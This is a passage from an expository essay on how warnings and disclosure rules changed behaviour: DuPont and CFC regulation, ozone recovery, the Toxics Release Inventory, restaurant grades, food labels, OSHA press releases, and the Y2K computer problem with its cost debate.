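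DuPont also had commercial reasons to want regulation. The loss of the aerosol market had left American producers with spare capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont could expect higher profits and fewer competitors if it sold substitutes. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme, as saying that the industry supported the treaty because it allowed companies to replace CFCs, whose patents had expired, with more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced them.

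The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. DuPont knew roughly which chemicals might work before the treaty, and that knowledge made it less afraid of regulation than its rivals. It developed and sold those chemicals only once it expected a law to remove the cheaper product. In 1986 it supported only a cap on production, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the ten that EPA proposed. It did not call for a complete phase-out until 1988.

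Public alarm had been enough to start the move away from CFCs in sprays because the substitute was cheaper. The substitute for CFC refrigerants cost several times more than the CFCs, and companies needed to know that their competitors would also have to switch. Buyers could bear the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

### Recovery

Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol, and its Ozone Secretariat reports that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. CFCs last for decades or centuries in the atmosphere, so the ozone layer recovers much more slowly than production falls. According to the 2022 international assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone was expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic,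 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

Single years are a poor guide to this recovery. The 2025 ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that isolates cold air over Antarctica. In the same article, scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century and think the hole would have been larger without the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals.

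An exemption in the Protocol may slow the recovery. It lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are holding recovery back. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade. Shoppers cannot see the leaks or avoid them by choosing a different product, so reducing them depends on chemical companies and governments.

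## Disclosure laws that changed producers

Johnson Wax told shoppers its spray cans were free of CFCs because worried customers would probably prefer them. Companies have much less reason to publish facts that put customers off, so governments sometimes force them to. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) uses the term "targeted transparency" for laws that make firms or agencies publish specific facts, in a standard format, to change a specific practice. American restaurants, for example, have to put calories on their menus, in the hope that customers will order lighter meals and restaurants will offer them.

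Most people ignore most of the information disclosed under these laws. Producers may still change their behaviour, because they care about the few customers who read it or because they worry about investors, workers, journalists and regulators. The evidence that this happens is uneven, and the best-known success has not held up well.

### From a published fact to a changed product

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how disclosure laws change companies' behaviour in six steps. A law (1) compels a company to publish new information (2). People who deal with the company take in the information (3) and act differently (4). The company notices (5) and changes its product or practice (6). For example, under a restaurant grading law, diners see a C grade in the window and go elsewhere, the owner notices the lost business, and the staff clean the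 kitchen.

The process can fail at any step. People use new facts only if the facts help them get something they want, make sense to them, and are available when and where they decide. A grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions. Figures on factory pollution usually don't, since a family choosing a house will not find them at the estate agent's. Companies can also be slow to respond. A car maker that loses sales because of a poor safety rating may need three or four years to design a different model.

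People may also use disclosed information for their own purposes. Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight. A dieter who uses the label to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat has not lowered their risk of heart disease.

Only a few customers need to respond for a company to care. Suppose a restaurant takes $100,000 a month, spends $60,000 on food and other costs that vary with the number of diners, and has fixed costs of $35,000. Its profit is $5,000. If a bad grade drives away 5 per cent of its customers, it loses $5,000 in sales and saves $3,000 in costs, so its profit falls by 40 per cent. If the owner cleans up in response, customers who never looked at the grade also benefit.

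Companies can respond to a disclosure law before anyone has read the disclosures. Fung and colleagues report that food companies introduced healthier products well before American nutrition labels became compulsory, and Weil and colleagues mention similar early responses by water agencies that had to report contaminants. These early responses make a law's effect harder to measure, because a researcher who compares behaviour before and after the law will count them as part of the earlier trend.

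### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, after a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, Congress required American manufacturers to report their toxic pollution. Each year they had to state how many pounds of each chemical each factory released into the air, water or land. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined whether the figures released in June 1989 were news to journalists and investors. Researchers usually test this with an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement on a given day that the wider market does not explain:

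$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $R$ is the return on the company's shares, $R_m$ is the return on the whole market, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the shares usually move with the market. If a share that normally tracks the market exactly falls by 1.2 per cent on a day when the market falls by 0.5 per cent, its abnormal return is −0.7 per cent.

According to Fung and colleagues, many of the polluting companies' shares fell after the first release because the figures were surprisingly high, but the reaction did not last. Massier and Römer (2012), in *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century*, found negative abnormal returns in Germany when a European register published similar data, even though the country already had advanced environmental regulation. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that the reaction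 also differed among three highly polluting American industries.

A fall in a company's share price suggests that investors expect the pollution to cost it money, but it does not show that the company then polluted less. The Regulatory Review, an online publication, describes a study by Anil Doshi and colleagues in which, after the government added chemicals to the list, factories owned by privately held companies improved more than those owned by publicly traded ones. If share prices had been the main pressure, the opposite would have been more likely.

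Executives of some major companies promised drastic cuts in releases nearly a year before the first figures were published, and reported releases fell substantially over the next decade. But some of the reductions were not real, because companies had only changed how they estimated or defined a release. Others came from switching to chemicals that were not on the list and may have been more toxic.

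The inventory also reports releases by weight, without adjusting for toxicity. Suppose a factory stops releasing 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent and starts releasing 50 pounds of something 100 times as toxic per pound. Its reported total falls by 950 pounds, but the new release is five times as toxic overall as the one it replaced. Journalists used total pounds to name the "worst polluters", which gave managers a reason to reduce the weight of their releases first.

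It is unusually hard to estimate how releases would have changed without the programme. *The Efficacy of Information Policy* (Winston, 2008) notes that no public data existed for most of these pollutants before the programme began. Researchers therefore cannot check whether releases were already falling, as they could for infant deaths or cigarette sales.

Residents probably contributed little to the reductions. Fung and colleagues found no apparent effect on house prices and little sign that communities put pressure on polluters, though Sanders later found that households did revise their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory covered more chemicals. Officials made more use of the data. Federal regulators had wanted stricter rules on toxic chemicals for over a decade but had lacked reliable figures to support them. Companies therefore had reason to fear new laws as well as bad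 publicity.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants in January 1998. Inspectors start from 100 points and deduct for problems such as rodent droppings, and the owner has to display the resulting letter grade. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hygiene scores had risen, that restaurants with good grades had gained revenue, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20 per cent.

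Restaurant hygiene grading became the standard example of successful disclosure. Fung and colleagues rated it one of three highly effective laws among the eight they reviewed. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world then adopted grades. Someone cited the finding on illness in 61 per cent of the adoption debates they identified.

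That finding depended on a comparison with the rest of California. In 1998, admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent elsewhere in the state. Jin and Leslie had data from 1995 to 1999, but Ho and colleagues obtained hospital records from 1983 to 2009, along with the cases that doctors and laboratories must report. The longer series showed a salmonella epidemic in Southern California that peaked in about 1994, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases fell across the region after egg producers introduced testing and vaccination, but there was no such fall in Northern California because it had not had the epidemic.

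Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants at all:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

*Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.*

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the other Southern California counties, as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but Ho and colleagues found about the same effect there as in Los Angeles.

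The model also had a technical flaw. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders as a second control, since restaurant grades should not affect appendicitis, for example. Let $F$ be the change in food-related admissions after grading began and $D$ the change in other digestive admissions, both in logarithms. With the rest of Southern California (SC) as the comparison for Los Angeles (LA), the effect of grading is

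$$(F_{LA} - F_{SC}) - (D_{LA} - D_{SC}) = (-0.19 + 0.19) - (0.08 - 0.09) = 0.01$$

which is practically zero. The original model, however, allowed only one trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison area. Here that trend would be the average of −0.19 and 0.09, or −0.05. Los Angeles then appears to have done much better than its neighbours on food-related illness and worse on everything else. From the same data, this version of the model produces an effect of −0.28, a fall of about 24 per cent.

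In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, think this unlikely. Illness fell immediately and by the same amount in those counties, although inspectors needed months to grade the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, and the decline had already begun in 1994.

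Grades may still prevent some illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, so a single outbreak can change the total considerably. In the corrected comparison for 1995 to 1999, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero with a standard error of 0.10, which is consistent with anything from an 18 per cent fall to a 22 per cent rise. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the findings about hygiene scores and customers.

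Higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) analysed over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grade did little to help diners choose. Scores varied more in New York, which introduced grades in 2010, but a restaurant's score in one year was a poor guide to its cleanliness later. Ho found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness there. Inspectors also spent more time settling the grades of lower-risk restaurants, which left less time for the most dangerous ones.

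About 400 American cities were already using grades in 1951, but the Food and Drug Administration dropped them from its model code in 1976. Some officials had worried that a good result would give customers a false sense of security, because conditions in a kitchen could change soon after an inspection.

### Food labels

Since 1994, American food producers have had to list fat, protein, carbohydrate and other nutrients on packaged food. The label has the same format on every packet, and shoppers can see it when choosing what to buy. But Fung and colleagues conclude that most shoppers did not change what they bought. Many did not understand terms such as "saturated fat", and others cared more about price and taste. As with the early smoking warnings, people with more education responded more. Sales of high-fat salad dressings fell further in supermarkets in high-income areas than elsewhere.

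It is unclear whether the labels improved health. Americans ate less fat in the early 1990s but no fewer calories, and their fat consumption rose markedly between 1997 and 2000. The labelling rules also did not cover restaurant meals, fast food or deli food, which accounted for about half of Americans' food spending.

Most manufacturers responded by adding products rather than changing existing ones. They sold a low-fat or low-salt version beside the original, so shoppers who ignored the labels went on eating the old recipe. A few attentive customers can therefore do less to protect everyone else than they can in a restaurant, where cleaning the kitchen for some diners cleans it for all of them.

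Some companies would have publicised their healthy products without a labelling law. Until the mid-1980s, American rules prevented manufacturers from advertising the health benefits of their food. Winston cites research showing that, once the government lifted the ban, people ate more high-fibre cereal and less fat. A compulsory label probably adds most for unhealthy products, since their makers will advertise other qualities.

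### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces American workplace safety rules, but in 2016 it and its state counterparts managed to inspect less than 1 per cent of the 8 million workplaces they covered. In May 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. This differed from most disclosure policies because the agency published the facts itself and named only the worst offenders.

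An earlier press release, from April 2009, was about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that faced $73,275 in penalties. It listed faults such as missing guardrails and suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how this publicity affected other employers. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA issued a press release only about the first. Let $V$ be the number of violations that inspectors later found at nearby workplaces in the same sector, and $P$ the original penalty. The effect is the jump in the average of $V$ at the cutoff:

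$$\text{effect} = \lim_{P \downarrow 40{,}000} E[V \mid P] \; - \lim_{P \uparrow 40{,}000} E[V \mid P]$$

OSHA did not announce the cutoff publicly, so employers had little chance to bargain their penalties down to just below it.

In Johnson's 2017 draft, an OSHA press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73 per cent. Inspections prompted by a serious accident also became less common, so employers were probably preventing injuries and not just preparing for inspections. In the published paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

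These figures warrant some caution. The draft gave a conservative estimate of at least 40 inspections, so the comparison evidently depends a good deal on the method used. It is also surprising that reading about another company's fine should have a larger effect than being inspected, since earlier research found that an inspection reduces violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 per cent. The design is much stronger than a comparison of national trends, but a second study is needed to confirm an effect this large.

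Johnson found that employers improved only in areas where unions were strong. Workers there were better able to use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay, even at workplaces without a union. Employers might have improved because they feared an inspection, just as drivers put on seat belts when they heard about police checks, but that fear alone would not explain why employers elsewhere failed to respond. The American Economic Association notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers could therefore weaken the policy.

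### Unreadable notices and hidden hazards

OSHA tried to inform workers directly with a 1983 rule that requires employers to display data sheets about the hazardous chemicals they use. In the studies that Fung and colleagues reviewed, workers could understand only about 60 per cent of the information, and only 51 per cent of the sheets were even partly accurate in every section. Most workers also had little choice about where to work. But the sheets helped some employers, who could remove the hazard. Employers used them when buying chemicals, and 30 per cent of those in one survey had switched to safer chemicals.

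Publishing one measure can also lead an organisation to improve that measure at the expense of something else. After New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart surgery, hospitals operated on more of the healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1 per cent risk of death and 20 with a 10 per cent risk. The expected death rate is 2.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest, it falls to 1 per cent, though nobody's operation has become safer. States can adjust the figures for risk, but doctors complained that the adjustments were inaccurate. Sicker patients also moved to better hospitals, which was a benefit, but a study of the report cards concluded that they did more harm than good.

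The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandated disclosure generally does not achieve its goals, and called it a "spectacular failure". They made an exception for brief, simple ratings such as restaurant grades, so the reanalysis of Los Angeles weakened their exception and somewhat strengthened their general claim. Winston had already gone further and found no persuasive evidence that any of the disclosure policies in question had worked.

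Their criticism applies best to laws that rely on ordinary people to read a notice and choose differently. Johnson's later study is good evidence that publicity can change producers when somebody else can pressure them. Winston's conclusion also sets a high standard, because a policy may have worked even if nobody collected the data needed to prove it. That is a real possibility for toxic pollution.

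### Which features mattered

The cases differ in several ways that might explain their results:

| Case | Comparable figures | Source of the data | Main pressure on producers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, but by weight | Companies | Regulators and bad publicity | Reported releases fell; effect on health unclear |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Government inspectors | Customers | Scores rose; no clear fall in illness |
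| Food labels | Yes | Companies | Customers | New products beside the old ones |
| Chemical data sheets | No | Companies | Possible lawsuits | Some employers switched chemicals |
| Safety press releases | No | Government inspectors | Workers in areas with strong unions | Fewer violations and accidents |

Comparable figures help people choose between products, but they were not enough to make food labels effective. Disclosure could also work without them, as it did when a press release described one employer and gave readers no way to rank the others.

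The number of producers also seems to matter less than it did for CFCs, where governments had only a few factories to control. OSHA's press releases influenced many separate employers. Some large companies with national reputations promised to cut toxic releases, but size can also protect a company from pressure. In Doshi and colleagues' study, large factories did worse than small ones in places with few other factories, perhaps because the community depended on them.

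The clearest difference between disclosure laws that changed producers and those that did not is whether someone could penalise a producer for a bad report. Workers with strong unions could, and so could regulators. American banks, for instance, must publish their lending by race and neighbourhood, and regulators use the figures when deciding whether to approve a merger. Fung and colleagues rate this law as highly effective. Winston is unconvinced, because the gap in home ownership between white and minority families shrank by only two percentage points between 1989 and 1998, and lower interest rates could explain that.

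Independent checks also matter, because a company under pressure has a reason to improve its figures in the easiest way. Companies measured their own toxic releases, and some met their promises partly by changing how they measured, whereas OSHA's inspectors found violations themselves. But independent inspectors don't guarantee reliable results, as the grades in San Diego and New York showed. Inspectors also need criteria simple enough to apply consistently, and Ho thinks New York's complicated criteria were a likely reason for its erratic scores.

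Five cases are too few to show which of these features is necessary. A disclosure law also leaves each producer free to do nothing, so Weil and colleagues think a ban may be better when the remaining hazard would be unacceptable, as with mercury in food.

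## The Year 2000 computer problem: a warning to the owners of the risk

The warning about the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, needed less outside pressure to be effective than disclosure laws usually do, because the organisations that had to repair the faulty computers would lose money if those computers failed. They spent an estimated $200 billion or more on repairs, mostly between 1995 and 1999, and very little went wrong when 2000 began. People still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

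### Two-digit years

Early programmers stored years as two digits, so that 1957 became 57, to save space on punched cards and in memory. This caused no trouble while every date fell in the same century. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer specialist, explained in the University of Pittsburgh's *Year 2000* (1996) that the fault mainly affects subtractions and comparisons. If a period starts in the 1900s and ends in the 2000s, then

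$$\text{computed years} = \text{true years} - 100$$

A pension program that uses two-digit years might find the age of someone born in 1934 by subtracting 34 from the current year. In 1999 it gets 99 − 34 = 65, but in 2000 it gets 0 − 34 = −34 and may stop the pension. For a loan that runs from 1995 to 2005, a bank's program gets 5 − 95 = −90 years instead of ten. Simple interest at 6 per cent a year on $10,000 should come to $6,000, but the program calculates −$54,000. A shop's terminal may reject a credit card that expires in 00 because the date appears to be earlier than 97.

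Errors could therefore begin years before 2000, as soon as a program had to deal with a later date.

The repair was simple in principle, since it meant finding every two-digit year and making it four digits. The New York Review of Books called this a huge and tedious job in practice, because dates were in obscure places in many kinds of program. Organisations generally listed their systems, ranked them by how much a failure would matter, repaired or replaced the important ones, and tested them with the clock set forward. They also made contingency plans, such as doing the work by hand.

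Many programmers used a cheaper repair called windowing, which kept two-digit years. With a pivot year of 30, for example, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It then calculates the ten-year loan correctly. But the fault returns when dates reach the pivot year, and two systems with different pivots can read the same digits as years a century apart.

### Thirty years of being ignored

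Robert Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960, according to a timeline in Time. The US government kept the two-digit standard in 1967, under pressure from the Pentagon, and few people reacted when Bemer published a warning in 1979. De Jager noticed the fault in 1977 as a new operator at IBM. Time's *The History and the Hype* reports that his manager laughed and said it would not be a problem until de Jager was 45.

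The deadline was as certain in 1977 as in 1997, but it did little to make people act while it was decades away. Managers could reasonably expect somebody to replace the system before 2000.

In 1993 de Jager published an article called "Doomsday 2000". The same year, staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, set their computers' clocks to 1 January 2000, and the missile-warning system crashed. IBM acknowledged the problem in 1995. In June 1996 American bank regulators called on banks to list their systems, set priorities and test them by the end of 1998.

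Politicians became involved late. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) reports that Senator Robert Bennett began hearings in July 1997 and urged President Clinton to appoint a national coordinator. Clinton created a council in February 1998 and put John Koskinen in charge. That December, officials from about 120 countries met at the United Nations. Koskinen recalled in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that probably half of them were unsure what the problem meant. In June 1999, 173 countries sent delegates to another meeting.

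### Investors, auditors, customers and lawyers

The US government made most companies tell investors about the Year 2000 problem rather than ordering them to repair their computers. Only 10 per cent of public companies' annual reports filed in early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000", according to the *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) by the SEC, which regulates American securities markets. The SEC issued guidance that October and strengthened it in January 1998, after which the share rose to 70 per cent. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway as the date approached.

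Many company disclosures about the Year 2000 problem were vague. Companies told Senate staff privately that they would rather pay a fine than see their share price fall. In August 1998 the SEC said companies should report how ready they were, what the work would cost, what the risks were, and what they would do if systems failed. Its chairman also wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies.

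Auditors became involved partly because an accounting rule required state and local governments to discuss the problem in the notes to their financial statements (Gauthier, *Required Y2K disclosures*). Internal audits also found that many lists of computer systems were inaccurate or missing.

Customers had a stronger threat. The Senate Special Committee warned that a supplier that failed a customer's review might lose that customer permanently. Sears, the department store chain, ranked its suppliers by how much it depended on them. It classed 82 per cent of its business partners, mostly small firms, as non-critical, so it could concentrate on the others.

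Companies could save one another much work by sharing test results, but they feared lawsuits if the results proved wrong. The U.S. *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) reduced that risk. In most private lawsuits, a readiness statement that a company had labelled as such could not be used as evidence against it. Anyone suing over a false statement generally had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. The Act also suspended antitrust law until July 2001 for companies that cooperated on repairs, unless they fixed prices or organised boycotts. Investors could still sue over what a company told the SEC.

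Coordinators shared test results. Koskinen's council set up more than 20 working groups for different industries. Engineers had feared that lifts would stop, but after about a year of testing they found no problem, so anyone who started later did not need to check them. In mid-1999 the chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the few systems in a chemical plant that were at risk.

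### What it cost

The most careful American estimate comes from Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, written for the Commerce Department. They put total spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists several higher figures:

| Who made the estimate | United States ($ billion) | World ($ billion) |
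|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | about 100 | |
| John Koskinen | | about 200 |
| International Data Corporation | 134 | 320 |
| Gartner Group | 150–225 | |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | | 500 |

Koskinen's figure is based on the assumption that the United States accounted for about half of the world's spending. The federal government's cost, about $8.5 billion, is much better documented.

These totals overstate what the warning cost, because many organisations replaced systems that they would have replaced two or three years later anyway. Suppose a company that could earn 6 per cent a year on its money buys a $10 million system two years early. It records $10 million of Year 2000 spending, but buying early costs it only about $1.1 million.

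### What failed

Many failures happened before 2000. In a survey by a computer industry association, cited by the SEC in 1998, 44 per cent of companies had already had disruptions. In later surveys the figure was above 70 per cent, though the public heard of almost none of these failures.

In January 2000 a US military intelligence satellite system failed at its ground station, and a bank problem delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. Seven American nuclear plants had minor faults in systems that did not affect safety. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January. The Senate committee collected hundreds of such reports. None involved serious disruption, and the committee could not confirm that the date fault had caused each one.

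A few of these failures are examples of what happened without repairs. Some shops that had not installed a free update to their card-payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an update could not open its accounts. These losses were real, but far less serious than the collapse some people had predicted.

The list of Year 2000 incidents is certainly incomplete, because owners had no reason to publicise a fault they could fix quietly. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, though reliable news services had reported problems in many of them.

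### Was the work necessary?

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that organisations should have repaired their most critical systems and otherwise waited to "fix on failure". Italy's official Year 2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did small firms, many of which had done little to prepare.

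Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. But a count of zero does not show that there was no risk. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, the chance of seeing none would still have been $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent. The record was therefore just compatible with about six in 2000. Six would still be far from a catastrophe, so a weaker version of the argument holds.

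Defenders of the work mainly cite test results. Koskinen reported that Los Angeles County had examined thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped, including those that paid staff and benefits. The county had a large repair bill to justify, but it based its estimate on an examination of the systems.

They also say that countries like Italy did more than they seemed to. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999 and how much multinational companies did at their foreign sites. Some organisations set their clocks back. Starting late was also cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank helped to create, reported that repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents later, because automated tools had improved.

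That could explain a large part of the difference in spending. Adjusted for the number of automated systems, spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of about 160. The fall from $1.50 to three cents a line is a factor of 50, though it applies only to software. Quiggin replies that if late starters could borrow everyone else's findings, Australia should have done the same. This is a good point for any single country, but somebody had to test equipment such as lifts before others could use the results. Large organisations also had less time to spare. American federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems in mid-1999.

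Small firms are a poor guide to what would have happened at a bank. ESJ's *Small Businesses Ignore Y2K at Their Own Peril* (1999) reports that 89 per cent of the small firms surveyed said their most critical software was less than two years old. Many banks and government agencies ran programs written decades earlier.

Fears that computer chips inside machines would fail proved greatly exaggerated. In early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail, but tests late that year suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent. Even a "failure" often meant only that a control panel showed the wrong date. Much of the spending on chips was unnecessary in hindsight, although only testing could have shown this.

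Quiggin argues that the overspending occurred because managers would be blamed for a failure but not for an unnecessary repair. Koskinen, on the other side of the argument, described the same incentive when he said that no manager whose systems failed in January 2000 could have defended themselves by pointing to the money saved. This incentive also discouraged people from correcting exaggerated fears. Stuart Umpleby, a management scholar, describes a British project manager who expected the effects to be small but kept quiet because the project needed the support of worried executives.

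Quiggin adds that lawsuits made this worse in English-speaking countries, and that only those countries became seriously alarmed. The spending figures do not fit this account well. Sweden had the highest adjusted spending of the 50 countries the Cooperation Center compared, and some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

### Why success is hard to prove

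A quiet January is what both sides would expect. Suppose that, if the danger was real, a country that did nothing had a 90 per cent chance of serious disruption, and that repairs cut this to 5 per cent. If the danger was imaginary, the chance was zero either way. For a country that made the repairs,

$$\frac{P(\text{quiet} \mid \text{real danger})}{P(\text{quiet} \mid \text{no danger})} = \frac{0.95}{1}$$

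so the quiet tells us almost nothing. For a country that did nothing, the ratio is 0.10, which is strong evidence that the danger was imaginary. Quiggin was therefore right to look at places that had done little. The argument is really about whether those places had done as little as they seemed to, and whether their computers were as vulnerable as American ones.

Because the fault was reproducible, researchers could have estimated whether advance repairs were worth their cost much better than they can for most warnings. They could have taken a random sample of systems, copied the unrepaired software, and run it on separate machines with the date set to January 2000. For each system, they would have recorded what broke, how long it took to fix and what the interruption would have cost, then compared these losses with the cost of repairing the system in advance. The sample would have needed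 to include old bank software, lifts and small firms' computers.

This would still miss what might happen if thousands of systems failed in the same week and there were too few programmers to fix them. A comparison of similar companies that had and had not made repairs would miss it too, because most of their suppliers had been repairing their own systems.

Governments did no such evaluation. Australia's final report ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin notes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there was almost no peer-reviewed research on the question.

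On the available evidence, large organisations with old financial software probably needed to repair it in advance, because tests showed that it would fail and the repairs took years. Many small firms, and many owners of machines with embedded chips, could have waited. The warning changed what organisations did, but nobody knows how much damage this prevented.

### Why the owners acted

Heeding earlier warnings had often meant giving something up or, for companies, no longer selling something profitable. Owners of computers only had to keep their own businesses running. A bank that could not calculate interest would lose money within days, whereas a CFC producer lost nothing when the ozone layer thinned. Brown and Campbell attribute most of the spending to millions of separate business decisions, although they also think public scrutiny increased it. Companies had less reason to consider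 how their failures might harm others, so regulators focused mainly on banks, telephones and electricity.

The fault was also easy to demonstrate. A manager who doubted the warning could ask someone to set a test computer's clock forward and watch what happened. Smokers could not test the warning about lung cancer this way, and nobody in 1974 could test the one about the ozone layer.

The date was fixed, so lobbying for more time, as DuPont had done over CFCs, was pointless. Once it was only a few years away, managers could work backwards from it to decide when testing had to start.

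Finally, engineers knew how to make the repair, and it threatened nobody's business, so no industry had a reason to spend decades denying the danger. Software companies could supply an update or sell a new version, and consultants earned fees. Some of these companies and consultants had an interest in exaggerating the danger.

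## Harm to oneself and harm to everyone

Personal risk explains only some of the responses to these warnings. Organisations repaired the Year 2000 fault to protect themselves, while CFC producers, who had no such motive, resisted controls. But most drivers ignored warnings about a danger to themselves, and many Americans gave up spray cans to prevent a harm spread over everyone.

Driving without a seat belt is a personal-harm hazard, meaning the danger falls mainly on the person who takes the risk. Ozone loss is a collective-harm hazard. It affects so many people that one person's restraint barely reduces their own risk.

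### When restraint pays

In the simplest model, people take a precaution when it lowers their own expected loss by more than it costs them:

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > C$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of harm without the precaution, $p_1$ the chance with it, $L$ the size of the loss, and $C$ the cost of the precaution in money, time and trouble.

Suppose burning rubbish in the garden does $1,000 of harm a year, and having it collected costs $100. If the smoke harms only the person who lights the fire, a warning about the smoke gives that person a good reason to pay for collection. If the same total harm is instead divided equally among a city's million people, the person who lights the fire bears a tenth of a cent of it, and would not pay $100 to avoid that if they counted only their own losses.

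If all million residents burn their rubbish, each suffers a million times a tenth of a cent in harm, or $1,000. They would all be $900 better off if everyone stopped. But whatever the others do, each resident saves $100 by continuing and loses only a tenth of a cent. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, though all would gain if all cooperated. A ban solves the problem if people who burn rubbish can expect to pay at least $100 in fines, but a promise to stop does not, because everyone gains by breaking it.

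A resident can therefore refuse to stop alone and still vote for the ban without hypocrisy. Stopping alone costs $100 and removes a millionth of the smoke. The ban costs the resident the same amount, but only if it passes, and then everyone else stops too. Something similar can happen even with a personal hazard. In the seat-belt experiment by Slovic and colleagues, more people favoured compulsory protection than expected to wear their own belts more often.

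The number of people the rule binds also matters. If it bound only 50,000 of the million residents, each of them would pay $100 to avoid $50 of harm. They would break even if it bound 100,000.

If doctors found that the smoke was twice as harmful as they had thought, a resident's private gain from stopping would rise from a tenth of a cent to a fifth of a cent, too little to persuade anyone to stop. The gain from a ban would rise from $900 to $1,900. So if people are self-interested, news about a collective hazard should affect their support for a rule far more than it affects their own habits.

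### Montreal and Kyoto

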